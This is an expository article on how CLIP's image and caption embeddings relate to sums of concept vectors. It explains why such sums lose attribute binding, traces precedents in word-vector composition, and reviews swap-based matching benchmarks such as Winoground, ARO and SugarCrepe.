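# Additive Structure in CLIP Embeddings and Its Bag-of-Words Behavior

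## How CLIP scores images against captions, and why a sum forgets who has what

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It measures how well a piece of text fits an image. It turns the image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and turns the caption into another vector of the same length. The pair's score is high when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. A user can classify a photograph without further training by scoring it against "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and choosing the caption with the higher score.

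Researchers have found that CLIP's vector for a combination such as "red cube" lies close to the sum of one vector for "red" and one for "cube". They have also found that CLIP often fails to tell "a red cube and a blue sphere" from "a blue cube and a red sphere". A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, but whether this explains the failure depends on which vectors are added.

### Two encoders and one score

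Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from two separate networks. The image encoder is either a convolutional network or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them together. The text encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 63 million parameters in its base size. It takes the caption as an ordered sequence of word pieces, and its internal state at the end of that sequence summarizes the caption. A linear map on each side then turns the summary into a vector in a space that images and texts share, and this vector is the embedding of the image or caption.

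So the text encoder receives word order, and the image encoder receives the layout of the scene. The architecture doesn't force either network to discard this information.

What the architecture does impose is independence. Neither encoder receives the other's input, so the image embedding is the same whatever caption someone later compares it with. The model cannot go back to the picture to check the color of the cube once the caption mentions a cube. Whatever is to influence the comparison must already be in the two vectors, which meet only in the cosine similarity

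$$s(x,y)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(y)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(y)\|},$$

where $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $g(y)$ the embedding of caption $y$. Scoring an image against a caption by this number is cross-modal matching.

*MS-Resampler* (2026) describes encoders of this type as the standard visual backbones of multimodal language models, which use many patch vectors from the image encoder rather than its single summary. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) notes in its review of vision encoders that CLIP also supplies representations for object detection, segmentation, video understanding and image generation.

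### The contrastive objective

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The only supervision is which caption came with which image, and nobody marked which word describes which part of a picture.

Training turns that fact into a guessing game. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, scale all embeddings to length one, and write $v_i$ for the $i$-th image and $u_i$ for its caption. The contrastive objective is

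$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{v_i\cdot u_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{v_j\cdot u_i/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the right image for caption $i$, out of all images in the batch. The loss is called symmetric because it includes both. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply differences in similarity turn into differences in probability. Radford and colleagues started it at the equivalent of 0.07 and let training adjust it, using batches of 32,768 pairs.

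Suppose a batch has three images, showing a red cube with a blue sphere, a dog on a beach, and a bowl of soup, each with a fitting caption. The first image has similarity 0.30 with its own caption, 0.10 with the dog caption and 0.05 with the soup caption (invented numbers). Dividing by the temperature of 0.07 and exponentiating gives about 72.6, 4.2 and 2.0. The right caption gets 72.6 out of 78.9, or 92% of the probability, and its term in the loss is −log 0.92, about 0.08. The loss is already low, and any vectors that separate cubes from dogs and soup can make it this low, whether or not they record that the cube is the red one.

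Now suppose a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere, with a matching caption, replaces the soup. If the text encoder gives the two cube captions the same vector, both have similarity 0.30 with the first image, the right one gets a 49% share, and the loss term rises to 0.72. Changing the image embedding can't raise that share above one half, so bringing the loss down requires a text encoder that separates the two captions.

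As Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, the later model SigLIP keeps the CLIP design but replaces the choice among all captions with a yes-or-no classification of each image-caption pair. Like CLIP, it compares an image with a caption through their embeddings.

### Factors, composites and additive embeddings

The vocabulary for describing sums in these spaces comes largely from Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*. A factor is a dimension along which concepts vary, such as color or shape, and each factor has several values. A composite concept takes one value from each factor: "red cube" takes red from color and cube from shape. A set of embeddings is additive (Trager and colleagues call it "decomposable") if every composite $z=(z_1,\dots,z_k)$ satisfies

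$$u_z=u_0+u_{z_1}+\dots+u_{z_k},$$

with a common mean $u_0$ and one vector per factor value. They call these per-value vectors ideal words, and obtain them by averaging over composites. An ideal word is not the embedding of the actual word "red". It records what "red" contributes across all the combinations considered, relative to the other colors.

One way to picture the condition is as a parallelogram. In an additive set, the step from blue cube to red cube is the same as the step from blue sphere to red sphere:

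$$u_{\text{red cube}}-u_{\text{blue cube}}=u_{\text{red sphere}}-u_{\text{blue sphere}}.$$

Additivity is a demanding requirement. Eight colors and three shapes make 24 composites, and 24 arbitrary vectors in a large space would span 24 dimensions. By Trager and colleagues' bound, an additive set spans at most one plus the sum of (values − 1) over the factors, which here is 1 + 7 + 2 = 10. A trained encoder may or may not meet this requirement, so additivity has to be tested.

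Real embeddings satisfy the equation only approximately. Subtracting the mean and the per-factor vectors from a composite's embedding leaves the interaction term, which depends on the particular combination. Trager and colleagues give "green house" as an example of a phrase whose meaning is more than green plus house.

An additive embedding can still identify a single object, because red plus cube differs from blue plus cube and from red plus sphere. Additivity also makes it easier to compare an image with all 24 labels, since this takes only 8 + 3 = 11 products with ideal words, which are then added to score each label.

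### Two objects and a swap

When a scene contains two objects, a representation has to record which attributes belong to which object. This is called binding, and the term also covers which object plays which role, as in "the horse is eating the grass". *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two descriptions of a scene. The feature code lists the features present anywhere in the scene, and the object code lists the objects present, each defined as a conjunction of features. Knowing the objects tells you the features, but knowing the features doesn't always tell you the objects. If a scene holds one cube and one sphere, one red and the other blue, the feature code is the same whichever one is red, so it leaves out one yes-or-no fact, whether the cube is red.

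Suppose an encoder embeds a caption as a plain sum of the concepts in it. Then

$$u(\text{red cube and blue sphere})=u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{cube}}+u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{sphere}},$$
$$u(\text{blue cube and red sphere})=u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{cube}}+u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{sphere}}.$$

The right-hand sides have the same four terms, so the vectors are identical. Cosine similarity cannot separate the two captions, for any image, and neither can any other score or any classifier trained on the embeddings. The open fact about the cube is gone before the comparison starts. (The argument does assume that "red" contributes the same vector wherever it stands. If the first-mentioned red had a different vector from the second-mentioned red, these two captions would come apart again.)

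Such a sum still records which concepts occur in the scene, but not how they pair up. If each concept has its own unit vector, perpendicular to the others, the scene is (1, 1, 1, 1) on the axes red, blue, cube and sphere. The query "red cube" is (1, 0, 1, 0), and its cosine similarity to the scene is 0.71. "Green cube" scores only 0.35, because the scene contains no green. But "red sphere" also scores 0.71, even though the scene contains no red sphere.

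In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trace a simple form of this difficulty to Frank Rosenblatt's 1961 work and use its later name, the "superposition catastrophe". Their example is a representation of colors and shapes that could equally stand for a red apple and a green pear or for a green apple and a red pear.

CLIP and its relatives are usually described as behaving like a "bag of words", a phrase Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) used in the title of *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. A model shows bag-of-words behavior when it scores an image and a caption by which concepts occur in them, regardless of word order or which object has which attribute or role. The standard test compares the score of the correct caption with that of a swapped caption, which has the same words but with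 the attributes or roles exchanged. The phrase describes how the scores behave, and it is a further claim that the embeddings themselves are bags of words.

### Summing objects instead of concepts

Addition is not the culprit in the example. Give each whole object a vector of its own, and add those:

$$u(\text{red cube and blue sphere})=u_{\text{red cube}}+u_{\text{blue sphere}}.$$

The swapped caption becomes $u_{\text{blue cube}}+u_{\text{red sphere}}$, which shares no term with the original. If the four object vectors are perpendicular, the two captions have cosine similarity zero. Mentioning the objects in a different order still doesn't change the sum, which is correct because "a blue sphere and a red cube" describes the same scene as the original caption.

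*A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2022) builds object vectors by an explicit rule. Each attribute gets a random vector of +1s and −1s, and the vector for a red square is the entry-by-entry product of the vectors for red and square. In high dimensions, this product is nearly perpendicular to the vectors it was made from and to every other product. The sum of the vectors for a red square and a blue triangle is therefore similar to both of those vectors but not to the vector for a red triangle.

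The drawback of a pure product is that the vector for "red square" has almost nothing in common with the vector for "red triangle", so what a network learns about one red thing does not carry over to another. Hersche and colleagues found that their image network could not generalize to unseen attribute combinations with purely multiplicative vectors, while an encoding that mixed products with sums reached up to 72%.

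A mixture of this kind is also the natural way to think about CLIP. Write each object vector as the mean plus its color vector, its shape vector and its interaction term, $u_{\text{red cube}}=u_0+u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{cube}}+i_{\text{red cube}}$. Add up two objects, do the same for the swapped caption, and subtract. The mean, the colors and the shapes all cancel:

$$u-u'=i_{\text{red cube}}+i_{\text{blue sphere}}-i_{\text{blue cube}}-i_{\text{red sphere}}.$$

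If scenes are sums of objects, a caption and its swap differ only in their interaction terms. This difference is exactly the amount by which the four object embeddings fail to form a parallelogram. When objects are perfectly additive in their concepts, the difference is zero and the sum of objects reduces to a sum of concepts.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, write the two possibilities as successive levels of approximation for a scene with objects $o_1$ and $o_2$:

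$$f(x)\approx u_{o_1}+u_{o_2}\approx\sum_{i}u_{c_{1,i}}+\sum_{i}u_{c_{2,i}},$$

where $c_{1,i}$ and $c_{2,i}$ are the concept values of each object. An embedding can satisfy the first approximation well and still bind. Only if the second were exact would binding be impossible. "CLIP embeddings are additive" can mean either, and the two readings have opposite consequences for the swapped caption.

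### What the evidence has to settle

So it matters how additive the embeddings are, and at which level. Even if concept sums account for most of the variation among embeddings, binding may not be lost. The interaction terms may be small but always point in the same direction, so a classifier could detect them.

It also has to be settled whether the assignment is absent from the embeddings or present and unused in matching. Let $v$ and $v'$ be the embeddings of an image and of its swapped counterpart, and $u$ and $u'$ those of their captions. If the model matches both images correctly, then $v\cdot u>v\cdot u'$ and $v'\cdot u'>v'\cdot u$, and adding the two inequalities gives

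$$(v-v')\cdot(u-u')>0.$$

This can fail because the text encoder does not separate the captions, because the image encoder does not separate the images, or because both do, but along directions that don't match. These failures look the same from the scores alone. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, point out that missing information would call for retraining the encoders, while misaligned information might need only a light adjustment on top of them. They therefore look for single-modality binding, meaning binding information that can be read from image embeddings alone or text embeddings alone.

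In the three-pair batch above, training rewarded binding only when the batch contained both the original scene and the swapped one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues hypothesize that contrastive training on web data gives models little incentive to encode composition, since concepts alone are usually enough to find the right caption. An early experiment by Radford and colleagues is consistent with this, at least for recognizing single objects. A network trained to predict captions word by word learned to recognize the categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, three times more slowly than one trained to predict only the unordered set of words. Still, an encoder can learn more than its loss requires, so a weak reward would not prove that the binding is missing.

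## Precedents: adding word vectors and ignoring word order before CLIP

Researchers working with word vectors met the same trade-off more than two decades before CLIP. Their field, distributional semantics, represents a word by counting which other words it occurs with, or which passages it occurs in, across a large body of text. Words with similar meanings get similar vectors. The easiest way to represent a sentence or passage is then to add or average its words' vectors, which discards word order.

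### Grading essays without word order

In *How Well Can Passage Meaning be Derived without Using Word Order?* (1997), Landauer, Laham and colleagues measured how much meaning is lost when word order is ignored. They used latent semantic analysis (LSA), which counts how often each word occurs in each passage of a corpus and compresses the table of counts into a vector for each word, typically a few hundred numbers long. The LSA vector of a passage is the average of its word vectors.

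Ninety-four undergraduates wrote essays of about 250 words on the human heart and also took a short-answer test on it. Two professional readers graded the essays. LSA was trained on 27 encyclopedia articles about the heart and circulation. To grade an essay, it averaged the readers' grades for the ten most similar essays and combined this average with the length of the essay's vector, a measure of how much relevant material the essay contained. The readers' grades correlated at 0.77 with each other, and LSA's grades correlated at 0.77 with the readers' average. LSA's grades predicted the short-answer results better than the readers' did (0.81 against 0.70).

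This version of LSA used human grades, which is a reason for some suspicion. A second version compared each essay with a textbook section instead and still reached 0.77 on the short-answer test. Essay length doesn't explain the result either, since word count had almost no correlation with the readers' grades (0.03).

Landauer and colleagues acknowledge that LSA gives two sentences the same vector if they use the same words, even when their meanings differ. In their example, one sentence describes an office worker with a drinking problem, and the other describes an office manager hitting a sales worker with a bottle. They argue that such pairs prove only that word order sometimes matters, and give almost no evidence of how often. They suggest that it is very hard to write a long, correct text whose words could be reordered to say something quite different.

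That seems right for student essays, but it also limits how far the result generalizes. An essay that swapped the roles of the left and right ventricles would get the same LSA vector as a correct one, and therefore the same grade. LSA did well because few students write such essays. Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis about CLIP, that it can do well in training without learning word order because it rarely has to distinguish captions that differ only in order.

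### Addition and multiplication

An essay has hundreds of words to narrow down its meaning, and a two-word sentence has much less redundancy. Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, compared ways of combining the vectors $u$ and $v$ of two words into a vector $p$ for the phrase. The two simplest are

$$p_i=u_i+v_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_i=u_i\,v_i.$$

In their invented example, the entries count how often a word occurs near "animal", "stable", "village", "gallop" and "jockey". "Horse" is (0, 6, 2, 10, 4) and "run" is (1, 8, 4, 4, 0). The sum is (1, 14, 6, 14, 4) and the product is (0, 48, 8, 40, 0). Multiplication keeps only the contexts that both words share, while addition also keeps those that only one word has. Exchanging $u$ and $v$ changes neither result, so both functions ignore word order.

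They tested whether the subject of a sentence can shift the sense of its verb. For example, "glowed" is closer to "burned" when the subject is a fire and to "beamed" when it is a face. They took 15 verbs with four subjects each, paired every sentence with one fitting and one unfitting alternative verb, and had 49 volunteers rate the similarity. Addition gave the fitting and unfitting alternatives the same average similarity, 0.59, while multiplication gave 0.42 for the fitting ones and 0.28 for the unfitting ones. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.04 for addition, 0.17 for multiplication and 0.08 when the subject was ignored. The correlation between the volunteers' own ratings was only 0.40. So addition had trouble even with a single phrase, where no swap was involved.

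Mitchell and Lapata also tried a weighted sum, $p=\alpha u+\beta v$, which can tell "house boat" from "boat house". It doesn't help with swapped captions. If every adjective has weight $\alpha$ and every noun weight $\beta$, both captions from the cube-and-sphere example become

$$\alpha(u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{blue}})+\beta(u_{\text{cube}}+u_{\text{sphere}}).$$

Multiplication can help, even though it also ignores order. Multiplying the word vectors within each phrase and then adding the results gives the two captions different vectors, as with the product vectors of Hersche and colleagues. But something else has to group the words into phrases first. Without that grouping, all four vectors go into one product.

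### Operations that keep the structure

Other proposals aimed at structure directly. The tensor product, which Paul Smolensky proposed for this purpose in 1990, stores every pairwise product of entries, $p_{ij}=u_i v_j$. It is a table rather than a list, and exchanging the two words flips the table about its diagonal. Its similarities are easy to work out:

$$\cos(u\otimes v,\;u'\otimes v')=\cos(u,u')\,\cos(v,v').$$

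If the vectors for red and blue are perpendicular, the tables for "red cube" and "blue cube" are perpendicular too. Adding up the tables for the objects in a scene therefore preserves which color goes with which shape. However, the tables grow quickly with the number of words. Two vectors of 300 numbers make a table of 90,000, and a third word increases it to 27 million.

Circular convolution reduces the table to the length of the original vectors by summing along its diagonals, $p_i=\sum_j u_j v_{i-j}$, where subscripts wrap around. A matching operation recovers a noisy version of either word from the result if the vectors' entries are random with mean zero. Convolution is symmetric in $u$ and $v$, so like multiplication it records which words are paired but not their order.

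Mitchell and Lapata (2010), in *Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics*, tested these operations on 324 pairs of phrases, such as "vast amount" and "large quantity". They compared each pair's cosine similarity with native speakers' ratings. The table gives the rank correlations for vectors built from co-occurrence counts.

| Operation | Adjective–noun | Noun–noun | Verb–object |
|---|---|---|---|
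| Addition | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Weighted addition | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Multiplication | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Tensor product | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Circular convolution | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Agreement between people | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Convolution performed very poorly, at least partly because co-occurrence counts are very different from the random vectors it requires. The ranking also depends on how one builds the word vectors. Topic-model vectors contain many near-zero entries, so multiplying them discards useful information. With these vectors, multiplication's correlation for adjective–noun phrases fell to 0.25, compared with 0.37 for addition.

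The table is weak evidence against structure, because the test never paired a phrase with the same words rearranged, so recording structure could not improve an operation's score.

Baroni and Zamparelli (2010), in *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, gave up the idea that both words need a vector. "Red" colors the outside of a Ferrari but the inside of a watermelon, so they treated an adjective as a function that turns one noun vector into another. Each adjective is a matrix, and the phrase vector is the matrix times the noun vector. Let $R$ and $B$ be the matrices for red and blue, and $c$ and $s$ the vectors for cube and sphere. A caption and its swap then differ by

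$$(Rc+Bs)-(Bc+Rs)=(R-B)(c-s),$$

which is generally not zero. If each adjective merely added a fixed vector to every noun, the difference would vanish. The matrices can bind because the effect of "red" depends on the noun, which is what an interaction term records.

To learn the matrices, Baroni and Zamparelli collected vectors for whole phrases from a corpus of 2.83 billion tokens, excluding punctuation, counting the contexts of each phrase as if it were one word. They then predicted the vectors of 26,440 phrases, leaving each phrase out of the training data for its own prediction, and ranked about 41,000 candidate vectors by how close they were to the prediction. The median rank of the true vector was 170 for the matrices, 257 for addition, 448 for the noun alone and over 1,000 for multiplication. The matrices did best, but each one holds 90,000 numbers and needs hundreds of example phrases,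 while addition, which came second, needs no training.

### Why adding word vectors works

Addition became famous with word2vec, a family of methods that learn word vectors by prediction. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, trained its skip-gram version to predict the words around a given word. Each word $w$ has a vector $v_w$ for its role as the given word and another, $v'_w$, for its role as context. The probability of seeing $c$ near $w$ is

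$$p(c\mid w)=\frac{e^{v'_c\cdot v_w}}{\sum_{c'}e^{v'_{c'}\cdot v_w}}.$$

Arithmetic on the resulting vectors can solve analogies. "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to "Paris" than to any other word, which matches the parallelogram of an additive set. Adding two word vectors often gives a sensible result too. The nearest neighbor of "Czech" plus "currency" is "koruna", and the nearest neighbors of "Russian" plus "river" are "Moscow" and then "Volga River". These are a few chosen examples. Mikolov and colleagues note that the meanings of phrases such as "Air Canada" do not follow from the meanings of their words, so they gave such phrases their own vectors.

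Their explanation is that adding vectors multiplies probabilities:

$$e^{v'_c\cdot(v_a+v_b)}=e^{v'_c\cdot v_a}\,e^{v'_c\cdot v_b}\;\propto\;p(c\mid a)\,p(c\mid b).$$

A context word scores high under the sum only if it is likely near both words, so addition works like a logical AND.

Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, offered a theoretical justification for this, and the title names its main assumption. Bayes' rule shows where it enters. If $a$ and $b$ occur independently of each other given $c$, then

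$$p(c\mid a,b)\;\propto\;\frac{p(c\mid a)\,p(c\mid b)}{p(c)}.$$

This matches the product above only if $p(c)$ is the same for all words. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) calls this assumption unrealistic because real word frequencies are extremely uneven.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, allow uneven frequencies but assume more about the geometry. In their model, a topic vector $c$ of length one drifts slowly as the text proceeds, and emits each word $w$ with probability $e^{c\cdot v_w}/Z_c$, where $Z_c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Take a few neighboring words that share a topic. Their joint probability is proportional to $e^{c\cdot(v_{w_1}+\dots+v_{w_k})}$, provided that $Z_c$ is about the same for every topic. If all topics are equally likely beforehand, the most probable one is

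$$\hat c=\frac{v_{w_1}+\dots+v_{w_k}}{\|v_{w_1}+\dots+v_{w_k}\|}.$$

The sum of the word vectors, scaled to length one, is thus the best guess at what the passage is about.

The condition on $Z_c$ holds if the word vectors spread evenly in all directions. Arora and colleagues checked the condition on vectors they trained on Wikipedia, and for 1,000 random topics $Z_c$ mostly stayed within 10% of its mean. But Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found that the vectors of a popular skip-gram variant occupy a narrow cone rather than spreading evenly.

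Both derivations ignore word order from the start. Given the topic, Arora and colleagues' model draws each word independently, so every ordering of the same words is equally probable. The derivations explain why a sum is a good summary of a bag of words. *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (2019) extends the model to pairs of words in a grammatical relation, and its composition rule is the sum of the two word vectors plus a term that depends on the pair.

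### From word vectors to transformers

Transformers receive information about word order, but many benchmarks barely require them to use it. When researchers pretrained language models on sentences with shuffled words and fine-tuned them on GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, performance dropped only slightly. It dropped considerably more when they also removed the position embeddings, the vectors that mark where each word piece stands. This suggests that the shuffled text may still have contained some information about order.

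Later work partly explained this. The original experiments shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces, so the pieces of each word stayed in order. Even when researchers shuffled the pieces, some information about order survived because sentence length and word frequency are related. The models pretrained on shuffled text did worse on several tasks outside GLUE, and fine-tuning often couldn't close the gap. As with the heart essays, how well a model scores without word order depends heavily on the task.

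Like word2vec, CLIP learns from what occurs together, and its training loss turns dot products into probabilities through an exponential, with images and captions in place of words and contexts. If a caption's vector is a sum of concept vectors, its exponentiated score against an image is a product with one factor per concept, which acts as the same AND as before. Trager and colleagues use this form to derive a probabilistic condition for additivity in CLIP, and other researchers have tried the composition functions above on CLIP's vectors.

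The theories do not fully apply to CLIP, because skip-gram has no sentence encoder. It learns one vector per word, and people add the vectors afterwards. CLIP's text encoder is a transformer that receives word positions and computes the caption's vector itself, so it could learn something closer to Baroni and Zamparelli's matrices than to a sum. If its embeddings are additive, training must have made them so. Training may be able to do this, since Mikolov and colleagues point out that highly nonlinear recurrent networks also got much better at vector analogies with more training data. But those vectors represented single words, and a caption's vector may have to represent two objects at once.

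## Matching tests: can CLIP tell a caption from its reordering?

In the two-way test, the model scores an image against the correct caption and a version with words swapped, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. The test needs only these scores, so researchers can run it on any model that rates image-caption pairs. When people call CLIP a bag of words, they are mostly referring to results from tests like this.

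### Winoground: two images and two captions

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built a stricter version, *Winoground*. Four experts in vision and language put together 400 items, each with two photographs and two captions. The two captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug", and each caption fits one photograph better than the other.

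Every item yields four similarities, one for each pairing of image and caption. An item passes the text score if each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other. It passes the image score if each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other. The group score requires both. If the four similarities were random numbers, an item would pass the text score a quarter of the time, and likewise the image score. To pass the group score, both correct pairings must have higher similarities than both wrong ones. This is true of only 4 of the 24 orderings, so an item would pass by chance one time in six.

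| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

ViT-B/32 is one of the smaller versions of CLIP, and most of the studies below use it. It scores far below people. An item can fail even when CLIP favors the correct pairing overall, so below-chance scores don't show that it prefers the wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first image has similarity 0.30 with its own caption and 0.28 with the other, while the second image has 0.25 with its own and 0.22 with the other. Both images pick the right caption, so the item passes the text score. It fails the image score because the first image has higher similarities with both captions, so the second caption is more similar to the first image (0.28) than to its own image (0.25).

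The two inequalities required for the text score add up to the earlier condition $(v-v')\cdot(u-u')>0$, and so do the two required for the image score. The condition is therefore necessary for passing either score, but not sufficient. In the example it holds, since the left side is 0.05. So a model can fail Winoground even if it has some usable binding information, when that information is weaker than the model's tendency to score one of the images higher whatever the caption.

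The results also vary with the type of swap. On 26 items, the swap involves both objects and relations and often changes a word's part of speech, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". CLIP's text score on these was 81%, compared with 77% for people. A bag-of-words model could match many of these captions correctly, since "watch" and "watching" are different words with different meanings. On the 233 items that reorder verbs, adjectives, prepositions or adverbs, CLIP's text score was 23%.

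### Winoground items that fail for other reasons

In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 400 items and tagged those that involve something other than composition. An item can have several tags.

- In 30 items the captions are not really rearrangements of the same concepts, because the swapped words belong to a compound or an idiom such as "banana split".
- In 46 items at least one caption fits both images, or fits neither very well.
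- In 38 items the decisive detail is small, blurry or otherwise hard to see, such as a person's eye color.
- 56 items have an unusual image and 50 have awkward or unusual text.
- 78 items need outside knowledge or extra reasoning. One requires reading the French words for hot and cold, and another requires knowing that lizards are cold-blooded.

That leaves 171 items without any tag. CLIP did badly on these too, so the tagged items alone don't explain its failure. Some tagged items lower the overall scores and others raise them. CLIP got an image score of zero on the 38 items with hard-to-see details, while the 30 non-compositional items were the only category where it beat chance on all three scores.

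Diwan and colleagues also had CLIP rank all 800 Winoground captions for each image. A model that recognized every concept but ignored word order would rank the correct caption and its reordering in the top two, apart from a few cases where other captions have similar content. CLIP ranked the correct caption in the top two for only 48% of the images, so many of them evidently give it trouble for reasons other than word order.

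### ARO: swaps on a large scale

Winoground's 400 items cover too many phenomena to measure any one of them precisely. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger benchmark called ARO, for attribution, relation and order. They started from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have labeled the objects, their attributes and their relations. They kept pairs in which each object takes up at least a quarter of the image's width and height, cropped the image to the pair, and filled in templates to produce a correct and a swapped caption.

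The attribution test has 28,748 cases, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" versus "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP picked the correct caption in 62% of them. The relation test has 23,937 cases, such as a horse eating grass versus grass eating a horse, and CLIP was correct in 59%. Chance is 50% on both tests.

The 59% somewhat overstates CLIP's accuracy because it is an average over 48 relations that weights each relation equally. "Grazing on", with 10 cases, counts as much as "to the left of", with 7,741. The left and right relations together make up 65% of all cases, and CLIP scored 49% on each. Weighting every case equally would bring the average very close to 50%.

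The order test uses captions from two standard collections, COCO and Flickr30k. The model has to choose between the original caption and four scrambled versions, such as "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair". Chance is 20%, and CLIP got 46% on COCO and 59% on Flickr30k, which is poor for such an easy task but far above chance. All five captions contain the same words, so a strict bag of words could only guess. CLIP's scores therefore depend on word order, but they mostly don't reflect which person or object has which attribute or role.

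BLIP, another image-text model, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 88% on attribution but only 32% on the COCO order test.

### Passing the test without seeing the image

There is an obvious problem with a caption about grass eating a horse. Nobody needs the photograph to reject it.

In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used two text-only models to measure how serious this problem is. One, Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. They counted the caption each model scored higher as its answer. On 9 of 10 existing benchmark tasks, including ARO's, such a "blind" model beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

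A high score on the older tests, such as BLIP's 88%, might therefore partly reflect a preference for sensible captions. CLIP's low scores look worse, because it did poorly even where plausibility alone would have identified the right caption. It is still hard to tell how much of CLIP's 62% came from binding.

Hsieh and colleagues therefore built a new set of wrong captions. They instructed ChatGPT to make COCO captions wrong while keeping them grammatical and sensible. They then checked the new captions against the images and removed any that were true. For example, a caption may still be correct after "child" is changed to "girl".

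The last stage balances the remaining text-only cues. For each case, it subtracts the wrong caption's plausibility score from the correct caption's, and does the same for grammar. The two differences give a point in a square centered on zero. The stage divides this square into a grid, pairs each cell with the cell opposite it through the center, and randomly discards cases from the fuller cell until both hold the same number. Then for every case where the correct caption looks more plausible by some margin, there is another where it looks less plausible by about the same margin. The scores no longer help identify the correct caption, so both blind models fall to about 50% accuracy.

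SugarCrepe has 7,512 cases. In some, the wrong caption replaces a concept with a new one, which a bag-of-words model can detect. In others, it swaps two objects (246 cases) or two attributes (666 cases) within the caption.

| Model | Training pairs | Replaced object | Swapped objects | Swapped attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Vera (text only) | – | 49% | 49% | 49% |
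| DataComp small, ViT-B/32 | 13 million | 57% | 51% | 50% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 91% | 61% | 64% |
| DataComp xlarge, ViT-L/14 | 13 billion | 96% | 65% | 67% |
| LAION, ViT-bigG/14 | 2 billion | 97% | 62% | 75% |

DataComp and LAION are public datasets on which other groups have trained CLIP models. The contrast between the columns is the clearest evidence of bag-of-words behavior in photographs. OpenAI's model picks the right caption nine times out of ten when the wrong one names a wrong object, but less than two times out of three when the wrong one keeps the same concepts. Scale helps much less with swaps than with replacements. The LAION model in the table has about 17 times as many parameters as OpenAI's, yet its score on swapped objects is nearly the same. On swapped attributes it scores 11 points higher than OpenAI's model, which is the best result of the 17 models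 but still 25 points below people.

Even so, with 666 cases, a model with a 50% chance of getting each one right would almost never score as high as 64%. A model would get that score if it knew the answer in 28% of cases and guessed at random in the rest. It is less certain that the score reflects binding, because the balancing removes only the cues that those two text models can detect, and a different language model might still find some. Plausibility can also interact with the image in ways that no text-only check would catch, for example when a color in the picture goes with one object much more naturally than with the other.

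### Simple scenes where neither caption is odd

Artificial scenes avoid the plausibility problem more thoroughly. A red cube is no more likely than a blue one, so a caption with the colors swapped is as plausible as the original.

Koishigarina and colleagues ran the two-way test on three sets of computer-generated images. CLIP got 56% on CLEVR, which shows simple colored shapes, and 51% on PUG:SPAR, which shows animals with controlled attributes. In PUG:SPAR, blue or grass is always on the left and red or stone is always on the right. A model could use this as a shortcut, so they made PUG:SPARE, which removes it, and CLIP got 50%. All three scores are lower than the 64% on SugarCrepe. One possible reason is that CLIP's success with photographs depends partly on which attributes usually go with which objects.

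Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, used similar shapes but designed the test so that the errors are informative. Their images show cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colors, and the model chooses among five labels, so chance is 20%. With a single object in the image, CLIP chose the right label, such as "red cube", 92% of the time, which shows that it can combine a color with a shape.

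The next task has two objects, say a red cube and a yellow sphere. The correct label is still "red cube", and the four wrong ones include "red sphere" and "yellow cube", which pair the color of one object with the shape of the other. CLIP's accuracy fell to 31%.

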